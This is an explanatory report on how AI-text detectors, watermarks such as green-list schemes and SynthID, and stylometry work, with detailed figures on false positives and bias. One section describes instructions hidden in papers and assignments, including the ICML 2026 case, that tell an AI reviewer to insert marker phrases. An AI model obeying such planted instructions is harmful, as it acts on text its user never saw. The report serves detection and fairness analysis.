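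Classifiers can learn to recognise quirks of such a collection instead of signs of AI writing. In one public dataset that Adam and colleagues describe, a human-written scientific text was all in lower case with spaces before the punctuation, while the AI text had normal formatting. A classifier trained on many pairs like that could do well just by looking for capital letters. Removing formatting quirks does not remove every false clue. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on measurable features such as vocabulary range and sentence structure. The features that mattered most differed markedly between two public collections, and the classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text because they had partly learned to recognise the collections.

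In 2024, Emi and Spero, the developers of another commercial detector, Pangram, described how they train it to make fewer errors on human writing. They ran an early version on a large collection of human texts and picked out those it wrongly flagged as AI-written. For each one, they had a chatbot write another on the same topic and of similar length, then added both to the training set and retrained the detector. Because each pair shares a topic, the classifier has to use some other difference to tell them apart. The process reduces errors only on kinds of writing in the collection, so it may not help with an unusual dialect or a specialised report.

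Turnitin has said that it divides a submission into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, scores each sentence between 0 and 1, and averages those scores to estimate how much of the text is AI-written. The overlap lets it score a sentence in more than one context. GPTZero scores the whole document and each sentence, and splits a document that is too long for its model into separate blocks. A highlighted sentence in either report has therefore not been tested independently of the text around it.

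The developers must also choose a threshold, the score above which the program flags a text. Suppose they run a detector on 1,000 human essays and ten score above 0.83. A threshold of 0.83 then gives a false positive rate of 1 per cent on those essays, though the rate may be quite different on other people's essays. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer human essays but miss more AI text.

Besides "human" and "AI", GPTZero has a third class, "mixed", for documents containing both. Its AI class includes a "polished" label for human drafts that an AI has improved. To make training examples for this label, the company had an AI correct human texts and kept only those where the amount of change fell within a range the company chose. A student whose course allows grammar correction should not be in trouble merely because GPTZero counts "polished" text as a kind of AI text.

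### What "98% AI" can and cannot mean

The main figure in a detector's report describes different things in different programs.

| Program | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| GPTZero | The probability its model gives to each class: human, AI or mixed |
| Turnitin | The share of the submission's prose that it classifies as AI |
| Pangram | The shares of the text that it classifies as AI-written, AI-assisted and human |
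| Originality | Its confidence that the label it chose is correct |
| Binoculars | A ratio, with anything below 0.901 counted as AI |

Suppose a chatbot wrote two of an essay's ten equal paragraphs and the student wrote the rest. If every program worked perfectly, Turnitin and Pangram would report 20 per cent AI, while GPTZero could report "mixed" with a probability near 100 per cent. These results would agree, but averaging them would be meaningless because the first number is a share of the text and the second is a probability. Adam and colleagues make a similar point about detectors with only two classes, where "50% AI" could mean either certainty that half the text is AI-written or an even chance that all of it is.

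Schnell adds that a percentage may only be a rank among reference texts, or a raw score converted to look like a probability. For "98% AI" to be the chance that an AI wrote this essay, the detector's developers would have to check that about 98 of every 100 texts with that score were AI-written. Those texts would have to be similar to the essay and come from a collection with a similar share of AI writing. In GPTZero's internal test collection, 60 per cent of documents contain AI text, which may be far from the share in any particular class.

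Some programs also adjust results before displaying them. GPTZero changes low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" results to "human", because false accusations are so harmful. Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a number for results from 1 to 19 per cent. A screenshot of "98%" alone doesn't show what the program measured, so anyone relying on a report should keep the whole report, along with the program's name and version, the date, and the exact text submitted.

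### Watermarks and the green-list test

A provider that controls the chatbot can make its text easier to identify by changing how the model chooses words. The best-known scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*:

1. Before choosing each token, the software puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
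2. That number determines how the software divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share, γ, might be a quarter.
3. The software slightly raises the chances of the green tokens, then draws the next token as usual.
4. To check a text later, a detector that knows the method recreates each green list and counts the green tokens.

A writer who knows nothing about the lists will pick green tokens about a γ share of the time. The test measures how far the actual count is above that:

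z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the total counted. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 28 of a text's 36 tokens were green, with γ at 0.25. The expected number was 9, so z = (28 − 9) / √6.75, or about 7.3. (The paper prints 7.4.) They propose a threshold of 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed.

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" puts the chance of 28 or more green tokens in an unmarked text at about 6 in 100 trillion. That figure relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for such extreme results in a short text. An exact calculation gives about 1 in 20 billion. That is still overwhelming evidence, but an expert who quotes the paper's figure in court could be embarrassed.

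Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If editing cuts the green share to 35 per cent, a 36-token text has a z of only about 1.4, but a 400-token text has a z of 4.6. Repetition can cause false positives, because a phrase whose second word happens to be green adds to the count every time it appears. The detector should therefore count each repeated phrase only once.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead of a green list. According to Desyatirikov's *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), the model first draws several candidates for the next token, sometimes with repeats. A secret key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate itself determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1. Candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and ties are broken at random. The winners go on to further rounds, each with a different key, until one is left.

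If two different words meet in the first round, each has an even chance of a 1, and the winner has a 1 if either word does. The winner therefore has a 1 about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a word in unmarked text. If both candidates are the same word, the contest changes nothing, so factual passages and computer code, where only one word may be right, carry less of a mark. The detector averages the zeros and ones over the whole text and checks whether the result is clearly above one half.

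Anthropic uses a version of this method for its chatbot Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Claude only fixes punctuation, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word, so an essay a student wrote in Polish and had Claude translate could test as strongly marked. The mark contains nothing that identifies the user.

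Editing weakens any of these marks. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) states that no strong watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting their attempts to remove it. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, OpenAI's textGrain catches about 80 per cent of marked 200-token passages, but only 17 per cent after a quarter of the words change, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). A missing mark is therefore weak evidence of human writing, and a detected mark is not certain proof of AI, since that setting wrongly flags 1 in 100 unmarked passages, far more than a z threshold of 4 would.

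### Who marks text in 2026, and who can check it

European law is the main reason for these watermarks. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had by then signed a voluntary code of practice for this marking. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Timewell (2026). Signing the code does not show that a particular chatbot's text already carries a mark.

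| Provider | Text that carries a mark | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; elsewhere only if a customer using its programming interface turns marking on | Access starts with researchers |
| Google | Gemini text | No public check for pasted text |

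Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists educational organisations, the media and regulators among those that may apply to use its detector. It does not list individuals, so an accused student may be unable to repeat a university's test. Six older Claude models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Text that a Claude model produced before it gained the watermark has no mark, even if the student did not edit it.

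OpenAI began rolling out text watermarking in October 2026. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, the rollout covers eligible users in the EU, which leaves out most students in Britain and the United States. Access to the text detector starts with researchers, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. OpenAI's public checking page accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but not pasted text. Google's SynthID covers text as well as images, audio and video, but its public Gemini check does not accept pasted text either, according to Vappingo, a proofreading company.

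Someone without the watermark key cannot determine whether a single essay is watermarked. Desyatirikov tried to find out whether Claude models had watermarks by sending them thousands of carefully designed requests. Ten versions of a published test found no watermark in a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the model had refused too many requests for the planned analysis to be conclusive. After Anthropic listed another model as watermarked, the same requests to that model began to produce a similar pattern, so a watermark is the most likely explanation. This evidence concerns the models, however, and the method needs far more text than one student's essay.

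### Instructions planted in a paper or assignment

A teacher or conference can create a simple mark without the AI provider's help, as in the hidden banana instruction mentioned earlier. A chatbot may ignore such an instruction or warn the user about it, so an answer without the chosen word does not show that a person wrote it.

In 2025 Rao and colleagues published a test for AI-written peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess one another's papers. The review's organisers make a long list of possible marks, such as unusual phrases or invented citations, and pick one at random for each paper. They then hide an instruction in the paper telling an AI to put that mark in its review. Picking at random from a long list reduces the risk that the mark turns up by coincidence, as an ordinary word such as "banana" can.

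Suppose a reviewer who has not seen the instruction writes a review that happens to contain n of the M marks on the list. The chance that one of them is the mark drawn for that paper is n/M. For many reviews, the chance of even one false accusation is at most the sum of these fractions:

chance of any false accusation ≤ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / M

The family-wise error rate is the chance of falsely flagging at least one human-written review. If there are a million possible marks, and 50 of 10,000 human reviews each contain one of them, this rate is at most 1 in 20,000. The organisers do not know which reviews are human, so they can count matches in all of them, which makes the limit more cautious. Style detectors have no comparable guarantee. This one does not require knowing how people usually write, because the organisers draw the marks at random.

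Some reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had agreed not to use AI. To detect violations, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted PDFs to include two particular phrases in the review, drawn for each paper from a list of about 170,000. In March they reported that 506 of these reviewers had broken the rule in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total. They rejected 497 papers submitted by those 506 reviewers.

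A list that long contains about 14 billion possible pairs. A human review that happened to contain 20 of the listed phrases would cover only 190 pairs, so its chance of a false match would be about 1 in 76 million. If all of roughly 80,000 reviews were like that, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 1,000. The mark is therefore strong evidence that an AI processed the paper. It is less clear how much of the review the AI wrote, because a reviewer could have asked for a summary and copied one phrase from it, though that would still violate a complete ban.

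A calculated false positive rate of 1 in a billion accounts only for coincidence, so it does not cover a person who comes across the hidden instruction and follows it, as a blind student using a screen reader may. Translation software or a change of background colour can also reveal the instruction. The hidden text therefore puts disabled students and those working in a second language at a risk that other students do not face.

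Planted instructions mainly catch students who don't read what they submit. A university that uses them should at least give screen-reader users a clean copy and ask a student how the word got there before making an accusation. It could also warn everyone in advance that assignments may contain text meant for AI tools, which would catch fewer people but treat students more fairly than a secret trap.

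### The limit on any detector

No detector can separate human and AI writing perfectly if both sources can produce the same text. Schnell shows how to calculate the smallest possible error. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a human source produces text x, and P_A(x) the probability that an AI source does. The total variation distance between the two sources is half the sum of the differences over all possible texts:

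TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. If half the texts come from each source, the best possible detector is wrong, on average, in this share of cases:

lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only three kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts |
|---|---|---|
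| Plain | 60% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 30% | 30% |
| Polished | 10% | 60% |

The differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so TV is 0.5 and the lowest possible error is 25 per cent. The best rule is to call plain texts human and polished ones AI, and to guess on the ordinary ones. No program can do better without more information.

A longer sample can give a detector more evidence. In the table's example, seeing two passages from the same source that vary independently lowers the minimum possible error from 25 to 17.5 per cent. Paragraphs of one essay are not independent, so a real detector gains less from each extra page. A watermark also helps, by adding a pattern to the AI's texts that people almost never produce by chance. Paraphrasing can make AI and human texts harder to tell apart again.

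The 25 per cent is an average over all texts, and the chance of error for a particular essay can be higher or lower. If human and AI texts are equally common, a polished essay has about an 86 per cent chance of being AI-written, while an ordinary one has an even chance. The figures also describe human writers as a group, and individual students can differ. The AI in this example writes polished prose six times out of ten. If a student does so nine times out of ten, a polished essay is weak evidence that the student wrote it.

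## How often detectors are wrong, and whom they wrongly flag

To find a real detector's error rate, researchers have to run it on texts whose origin they know and count its mistakes. They can't calculate the rate from theory, because nobody knows how likely human writers or chatbots are to produce each possible essay.

Researchers who test detectors mostly use human writing from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They generate the AI writing themselves, ideally with models that people use now, because a detector may recognise an old model's writing but miss its successor's. The texts should also match the disputed work in genre and length, since results for 900-word extracts from novels are a poor guide to a 250-word lab report. Researchers should fix the threshold in advance, because a university has to use one setting on essays it has not yet seen. They should also give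 a confidence interval, the range of true error rates that fit their result reasonably well.

### What a test with no errors can prove

Suppose a detector flags none of 300 human texts. If its true false positive rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Researchers usually rule out a rate only if it would produce so good a result less than 5 per cent of the time, so a true rate of just under 1 per cent remains possible. For n texts, the highest rate that remains possible, p, comes from

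(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a detector wrongly flags none of n human-written texts, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no mistakes on 40 texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 texts without a mistake.

The rule of three assumes that the texts are independent. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran three commercial detectors on 495 passages of human writing, and two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none. The rule puts their true rates of wrongly flagging human writing below about 0.6 per cent. But the passages came from only 99 authors, five from each, and passages by the same author tend to resemble each other. If a detector gave the same result for all five of an author's passages, the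 test would in effect cover only 99 independent texts, and the limit would be about 3 per cent.

### The tests of 2023

The best-known evidence against detectors is now old. As Schnell recounts, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3 per cent. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6 per cent, because the detectors were reacting to predictable wording.

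In the same year, Weber-Wulff and colleagues compared 14 tools on 54 texts. Twelve of the tools were public and two were commercial, including Turnitin's detector, which the company gave them access to. No tool reached 80 per cent accuracy, and most of the mistakes were AI texts that passed as human. Only nine of the texts were ordinary human writing in English, too few to measure the false positive rate usefully. Even a tool that was right about all nine could have had a true false positive rate of up to 28 per cent.

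GPTZero also tended to label text as human in 2023. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that it cleared 98.1 per cent of human-written abstracts but caught only 24.3 per cent of ChatGPT's. In Epoch AI's test three years later, it missed 2 of 297 passages that chatbots had written from a simple request. The two tests used different texts, but the change is too large for the 2023 figures to be quoted as a description of current products.

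### Admissions essays written before ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence on writing by students. It uses 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants submitted the essays from 2020, 2021 and 2022 before ChatGPT came out or within about a day of its release, so almost any flag for AI writing in them is a mistake. The applications are also private, so detector companies are unlikely to have trained their software on them.

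| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three yearly figures. Counting "mixed" results as accusations makes Pangram's errors more than ten times as common, so a Pangram flag is weak evidence unless the accuser gives the exact label.

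The last column shows how a low error rate per essay adds up for a person. If errors are independent and the rate is 0.1 per cent per essay, a student who submits 40 assignments during a degree has about a 4 per cent chance of at least one false flag. The errors here were nearly independent, falling only slightly more often on the same people than chance would predict. In Pangram's worst year, independent errors at 2.8 per cent per essay would have affected about 13 per cent of applicants, and the actual figure was 11.9 per cent.

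Preparing the file differently can also change the result. Before scoring, Isley and colleagues used a language model to remove headers, essay questions and formatting marks. This changed the label on 1,015 essays, about 2.7 per cent of the total across all six years, and 865 of them went from AI to not AI. A tutor who uploads a whole file, including the assignment question, may therefore get a different result from one who pastes in only the student's text.

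### Audits of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the largest independent audit of these three products. It used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres from novels to restaurant reviews, and matching passages written by four AI models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, included a smaller check on 200 human texts from a public test collection. The table compares the false positive rates from both studies with Epoch AI's.

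| Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 passages in six genres (threshold 0.5) | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 495 passages of fiction, blogs and science | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| 200 abstracts, posts and articles | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 1,992 passages, and the rule of three therefore puts its true false positive rate for writing of that kind below about 0.15 per cent. Jabarian and Imas also report how the detectors perform when the permitted false positive rate is only 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,992 is too small to test a rate that low, because it would contain only 0.2 false positives on average. A detector meets the limit here if it wrongly flags none of these passages.

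Their audit also shows how much the choice of threshold matters. They first gave each detector the threshold that worked best for each genre on the same texts they were testing. Originality then missed less than 5 per cent of AI passages in every genre. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is closer to what a customer would experience, it missed 37 per cent of the passages by Claude Opus 4, one of the four models.

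A detector's developers may have trained it on some of the restaurant reviews, old novels and Wikipedia pages in these tests, which have been online for years. The admissions essays do not have this weakness. Epoch AI's human passages were by well-known writers, whose prose is not much like a first-year student's.

### The companies' own figures, and Turnitin

Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports 99 per cent accuracy for their product, Pangram, a 9.24 per cent false positive rate for Originality, and a 10.02 per cent miss rate for GPTZero. The audits support the claim about Pangram on ordinary text. Originality and GPTZero did better in the audits than in Pangram's own test, although all three products changed between the test and the audits.

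Turnitin probably matters more to students than any of these, because many universities already use it to check for plagiarism. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* gives a false positive rate of less than 1 per cent. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023), this figure comes from the company's analysis of 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT, and covers documents in which the program finds more than 20 per cent AI writing. The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects the result, but Turnitin chose the papers and counted the errors itself. The company gives a rate of about 4 per cent for single sentences, so an entirely human essay of 100 sentences would have four highlighted on average.

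Independent tests of Turnitin are much smaller. Lucky Atamhenwan tested it on 81 essays, some written by students, some by chatbots and some by both. It flagged none of the fully human essays, but Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that it tended to overstate light AI use and understate heavy use. This result is consistent with Turnitin's claim but is too small to confirm it. Even if all 81 essays had been human, flagging none of them would still be consistent with a false positive rate as high as 3.6 per cent. Turnitin refused to let Businessweek test its detector, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*.

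*Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of AI Content Detectors in Academic Contexts* (Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah, 2026) tested Turnitin and Originality on 192 texts, including essays by learners of English. According to a second-hand account, Arab World Books' *The False Positive Epidemic*, the two tools' overall accuracy was 69 and 61 per cent, and accuracy on texts that mixed human and AI writing was nearly zero. The overall figures include errors on these mixed texts, so they are not false positive rates, although critics quote them as if four in ten students would be falsely accused. The texts were of four kinds, and if a quarter were mixed, a tool that got all of those wrong and everything else right would score only 75 per cent.

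### Why the results disagree

Some published false positive rates are close to 100 per cent. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, using the versions from before and after professional editing. On the documents from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate was 0.0 per cent for Binoculars, 25 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT and 100 per cent for a method based on how highly a language model ranks each word.

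The extreme figures are due in large part to the threshold. Several of these methods produce a raw statistic with no natural scale from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues converted every output to that scale and applied the same threshold of 0.5 to all of them. A method that flags every human text at 0.5 might still separate human from AI text at 0.9, but this study can't show whether it does, because it included no AI texts. Without AI texts, a false-positive rate near zero does not prove that a detector works either, since a program that labelled everything human would also have a rate of zero. The study also left out commercial detectors, which universities are more likely to use.

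Three papers report very different results for a free detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, an early model. It wrongly flagged 93 per cent of Park and colleagues' original documents, and a version of it flagged 95 per cent of Jabarian and Imas's human passages. But it flagged only 1.7 per cent of the roughly 60,000 Reddit posts that Chambers and Kelley tested in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026). Genre alone doesn't seem enough to explain so wide a gap. The detector calculates one probability for "real" and one for "fake", and confusing the two would roughly turn one result into the other, but none of the three papers contains evidence that this happened.

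In other studies, researchers only assume that people wrote the texts. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from four fields. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent and GPTZero 8.9 per cent. Karr and colleagues do not call the flagged abstracts false positives, because some of the later authors may have used AI.

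| Field, 2023–25 | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

Real AI use explains the differences between fields at least as well as uneven detector behaviour, which Karr and colleagues infer from them. If the ordinary style of theology triggered these detectors, they should also have flagged some of the 74 older theology abstracts. They flagged none, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4 per cent, far below 26.6 per cent. Human writers may have picked up chatbots' habits since 2015, but their style would have had to change a great deal to explain the gap.

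Detectors also disagree about individual texts, as they did over the essay by Newby, the Adelphi student. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, took 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human, and ran GPTZero on them. Counting GPTZero's "mixed" as AI, the two disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those it was Pangram that had called the article AI. At least one detector was wrong each time, but nobody knew who had written the articles. (Pangram's founders were among the researchers.)

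### Second-language writers

Liang's result shaped the common belief that detectors are biased against people who learned English later. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, concludes that false positive rates vary widely but are highest for students in this group. That conclusion was well founded for the detectors of 2023. The evidence on newer detectors is more favourable, but it covers few products.

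Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken TOEFL or IELTS, another English test. This result calls for caution because applicants to a competitive American master's programme write better English than many students do, and because there were so few false flags that a somewhat higher rate for one group could have gone unnoticed.

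Schnell also reports that Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found near-perfect accuracy and no disadvantage for non-native writers. Hao (2026) explains in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that detection is easier on such tests because the questions and time limit are fixed and the testing organisation has thousands of genuine answers to train on. A university that buys a general-purpose detector for coursework has none of these advantages.

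A human editor's corrections to the English can raise or lower a detector's score. In Park and colleagues' study, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate on the pre-ChatGPT documents from about 25 to 32 per cent and lowered the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, from about 17 to 8 per cent. (The paper's tables give slightly different sizes for these changes.) A student who paid for permitted proofreading should keep the unedited draft, because the editing may have raised the score.

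### Autistic writers

Several autistic students and academics have said that others mistook their formal or repetitive prose for a chatbot's. Chambers and Kelley's study is the only direct test described here, and it is weak evidence either way. They compared Reddit posts from communities for autistic people with posts from general ones. The old GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9 per cent of the posts from autistic communities and 1.5 per cent of the general posts. When they cut the posts to exactly 300 words to remove the effect of length, it flagged 1.7 and 1.2 per cent.

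The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to about five extra false flags per 1,000 posts. Nobody checked who was autistic, so the groups overlap, and some posts may have been written by an AI. Most importantly, universities do not use this detector, so the study provides no evidence about whether Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin is fair to autistic writers.

It is also unclear whether detectors are racially biased. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers said this. The survey measured accusations, which may begin with a teacher's suspicion and involve no detector.

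### Short texts

Most detectors have a minimum text length. Turnitin recommends at least 300 words and has said, according to Chambers and Kelley, that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only below that length. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately. Pangram wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the short product reviews and GPTZero 3 per cent, while Originality returned no score for some of the short passages. These figures rest on a few dozen texts in each genre and on thresholds fitted to those texts, so the rates for a real discussion post or short exam answer could well be higher.

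### Formulaic genres

The University of Kentucky's CELT warns that boilerplate, descriptions of methods and standard definitions are more likely to be falsely flagged. That is a sound concern for detectors that rely on predictable wording, but there is little sign of the problem in the recent commercial results. At the ordinary threshold, Pangram flagged none of Jabarian and Imas's 192 résumés, which are highly formulaic. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality's 19 mistakes were in fiction and only one was in scientific writing.

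None of these studies used legal briefs or expert reports. A lawyer who receives a detector score for a brief therefore has no measured error rate for that kind of document, even if the detector performs well on essays.

### Human writing that an AI has edited

Detectors flag human drafts far more often after a chatbot has revised them. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram then flagged 64 per cent of the 2013–15 abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38 per cent, although neither had flagged any of the originals. Karr and colleagues describe these as light edits that guidelines allow, but they asked Gemini to improve the prose, not just correct the grammar, and many courses would forbid that much help.

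The result also depends on which chatbot did the editing. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes a test of the detector Originality on human-written Arabic articles. The detector correctly labelled 92 per cent of the originals as human-written. After light polishing, the figure was 90 per cent for articles edited by Claude 4 Sonnet, 23 per cent for those edited by GPT-4o and 12 per cent for those edited by a Mistral model.

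Whether any of these flags is a mistake depends on how much help the rules allowed, which the score does not show.

### How much AI writing detectors miss

Commercial detectors rarely miss AI text that was generated from a simple request and left unedited. Epoch AI generated 297 such passages with three leading models of spring 2026, and Pangram missed none, Originality one and GPTZero two. On a harder set of 297 AI passages, Pangram missed 10 per cent, GPTZero 11 and Originality 18. They missed between 24 and 29 per cent of the scientific passages in that set.

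Published figures differ widely on how often detectors catch AI text that someone has rewritten to avoid detection. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. In Karr and colleagues' study, both detectors missed more than 96 per cent. The two teams used different rewriting software and detector versions. A "human" result is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, especially if the suspect had a strong reason to hide the use of AI.

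These misses also make detectors less fair. Students who try to avoid detection mostly succeed, so a larger share of those flagged will be students who were careless or who openly used AI for permitted editing.

### Why some universities drop detectors and others keep them

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the previous year, so even the company's claimed false-positive rate of 1 per cent could have meant about 750 false flags. The University of Kentucky has no licence for a detector, and its teaching centre advises against using one for assessment. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* says that repeated checks of the same text can give very different scores.

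The University of Oxford's *The Question of AI Detection* says Australian universities used detectors to accuse about 6,000 students, many of them wrongly. The number appears to come from Australian Catholic University, which had nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, according to ABC News. About 90% concerned AI, and the university dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals. A dismissed case is not always a false positive, since the evidence may have been too weak to prove misconduct. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in 2025.

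Many institutions have kept their detectors. In a 2024 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, two-thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that universities worldwide use Turnitin's software, and that it classified 19.4 per cent of American students' work as more than 80 per cent AI-generated.

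The case for keeping a detector is stronger than it was when Vanderbilt made its decision. Isley and colleagues found a false-flag rate of about 1 in 1,000 for the best labels. At that rate, 75,000 papers would produce about 75 false flags, not 750. Without a detector, tutors also have to fall back on their own impressions. In the same study, admissions officers rated 100 essays, and their ratings would have ranked a random AI essay as more suspicious than a random human one only 70 per cent of the time. That comparison favours the software, however, because the study treated GPTZero's labels as the right answers.

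The main objection, which the Oxford page quotes from a 2026 analysis by Bassett and colleagues, is that false positives are "indistinguishable from genuine cases". This is true of any single flagged essay, and 75 students a year would each have to persuade a panel that the detector was wrong. But universities could still measure the false positive rate. Most hold thousands of essays from before ChatGPT and could run their detector on them, if privacy rules and students' rights in the work allow it. If the detector flagged none of 3,000, its true false positive rate on such essays would probably be below 1 in 1,000. The university would have to repeat the test after each major update to the detector, and old essays cannot show how students' own writing has changed since 2022.

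## Comparing the work with the person's own writing and with chatbot answers

A detector compares an essay with human and AI writing in general, but a tutor who has the student's earlier essays can ask whether the same person wrote all of them. Researchers call this authorship verification, a branch of stylometry (the measurement of writing habits). It requires the disputed text, samples the person certainly wrote, and texts by other people for comparison. Without the comparison texts, a tutor might take the overuse of "however" in two essays as a sign that the same student wrote both, even if half the class overuses it too.

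Writing samples known to be the person's own are harder to find than they used to be, because an AI may have written last year's coursework too. Supervised exam answers are safer, although people write differently in exams.

Authorship verification relies on combinations of writing habits. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) gives the example of the Unabomber, who mailed bombs to people in the United States. Twelve expressions that are ordinary on their own, including "at any rate" and "presumably", formed an unusual combination that connected his manifesto with earlier writings by Ted Kaczynski.

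### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows published the best-known stylometric measure in 2002. It uses very common words such as "the" and "of", which people choose with little thought whatever they are writing about. For each word, the analyst calculates a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the text's use of the word lies above or below the comparison group's average:

z = (frequency in the text − group average) / group standard deviation

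Delta is the average gap between two texts' z-scores over m words:

Δ(Q, A) = (1/m) × Σ |zᵢ(Q) − zᵢ(A)|

Q is the disputed text and A is a candidate's known writing. The table gives invented frequencies per 100 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Group average | Standard deviation | Disputed essay | Student's earlier work | Classmate's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.8 (+1.0) | 5.6 (−0.5) | 6.4 (+0.5) |
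| of | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.75 (+1.5) | 2.75 (−0.5) | 3.5 (+1.0) |
| but | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 (−1.5) | 0.7 (+1.0) | 0.3 (−1.0) |

The gaps between the disputed essay and the student's earlier work are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, so Delta, their average, is 2.0. For the classmate, every gap is 0.5, so Delta is 0.5. Without the z-scores, "the" would affect Delta the most because it is so common.

*Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles?* (2026) applies Delta to the New Testament and treats the candidate with the lowest value as the probable author. That rule is risky here because some candidate always has the lowest Delta, even if none of them wrote the text. Real analyses use far more than three words.

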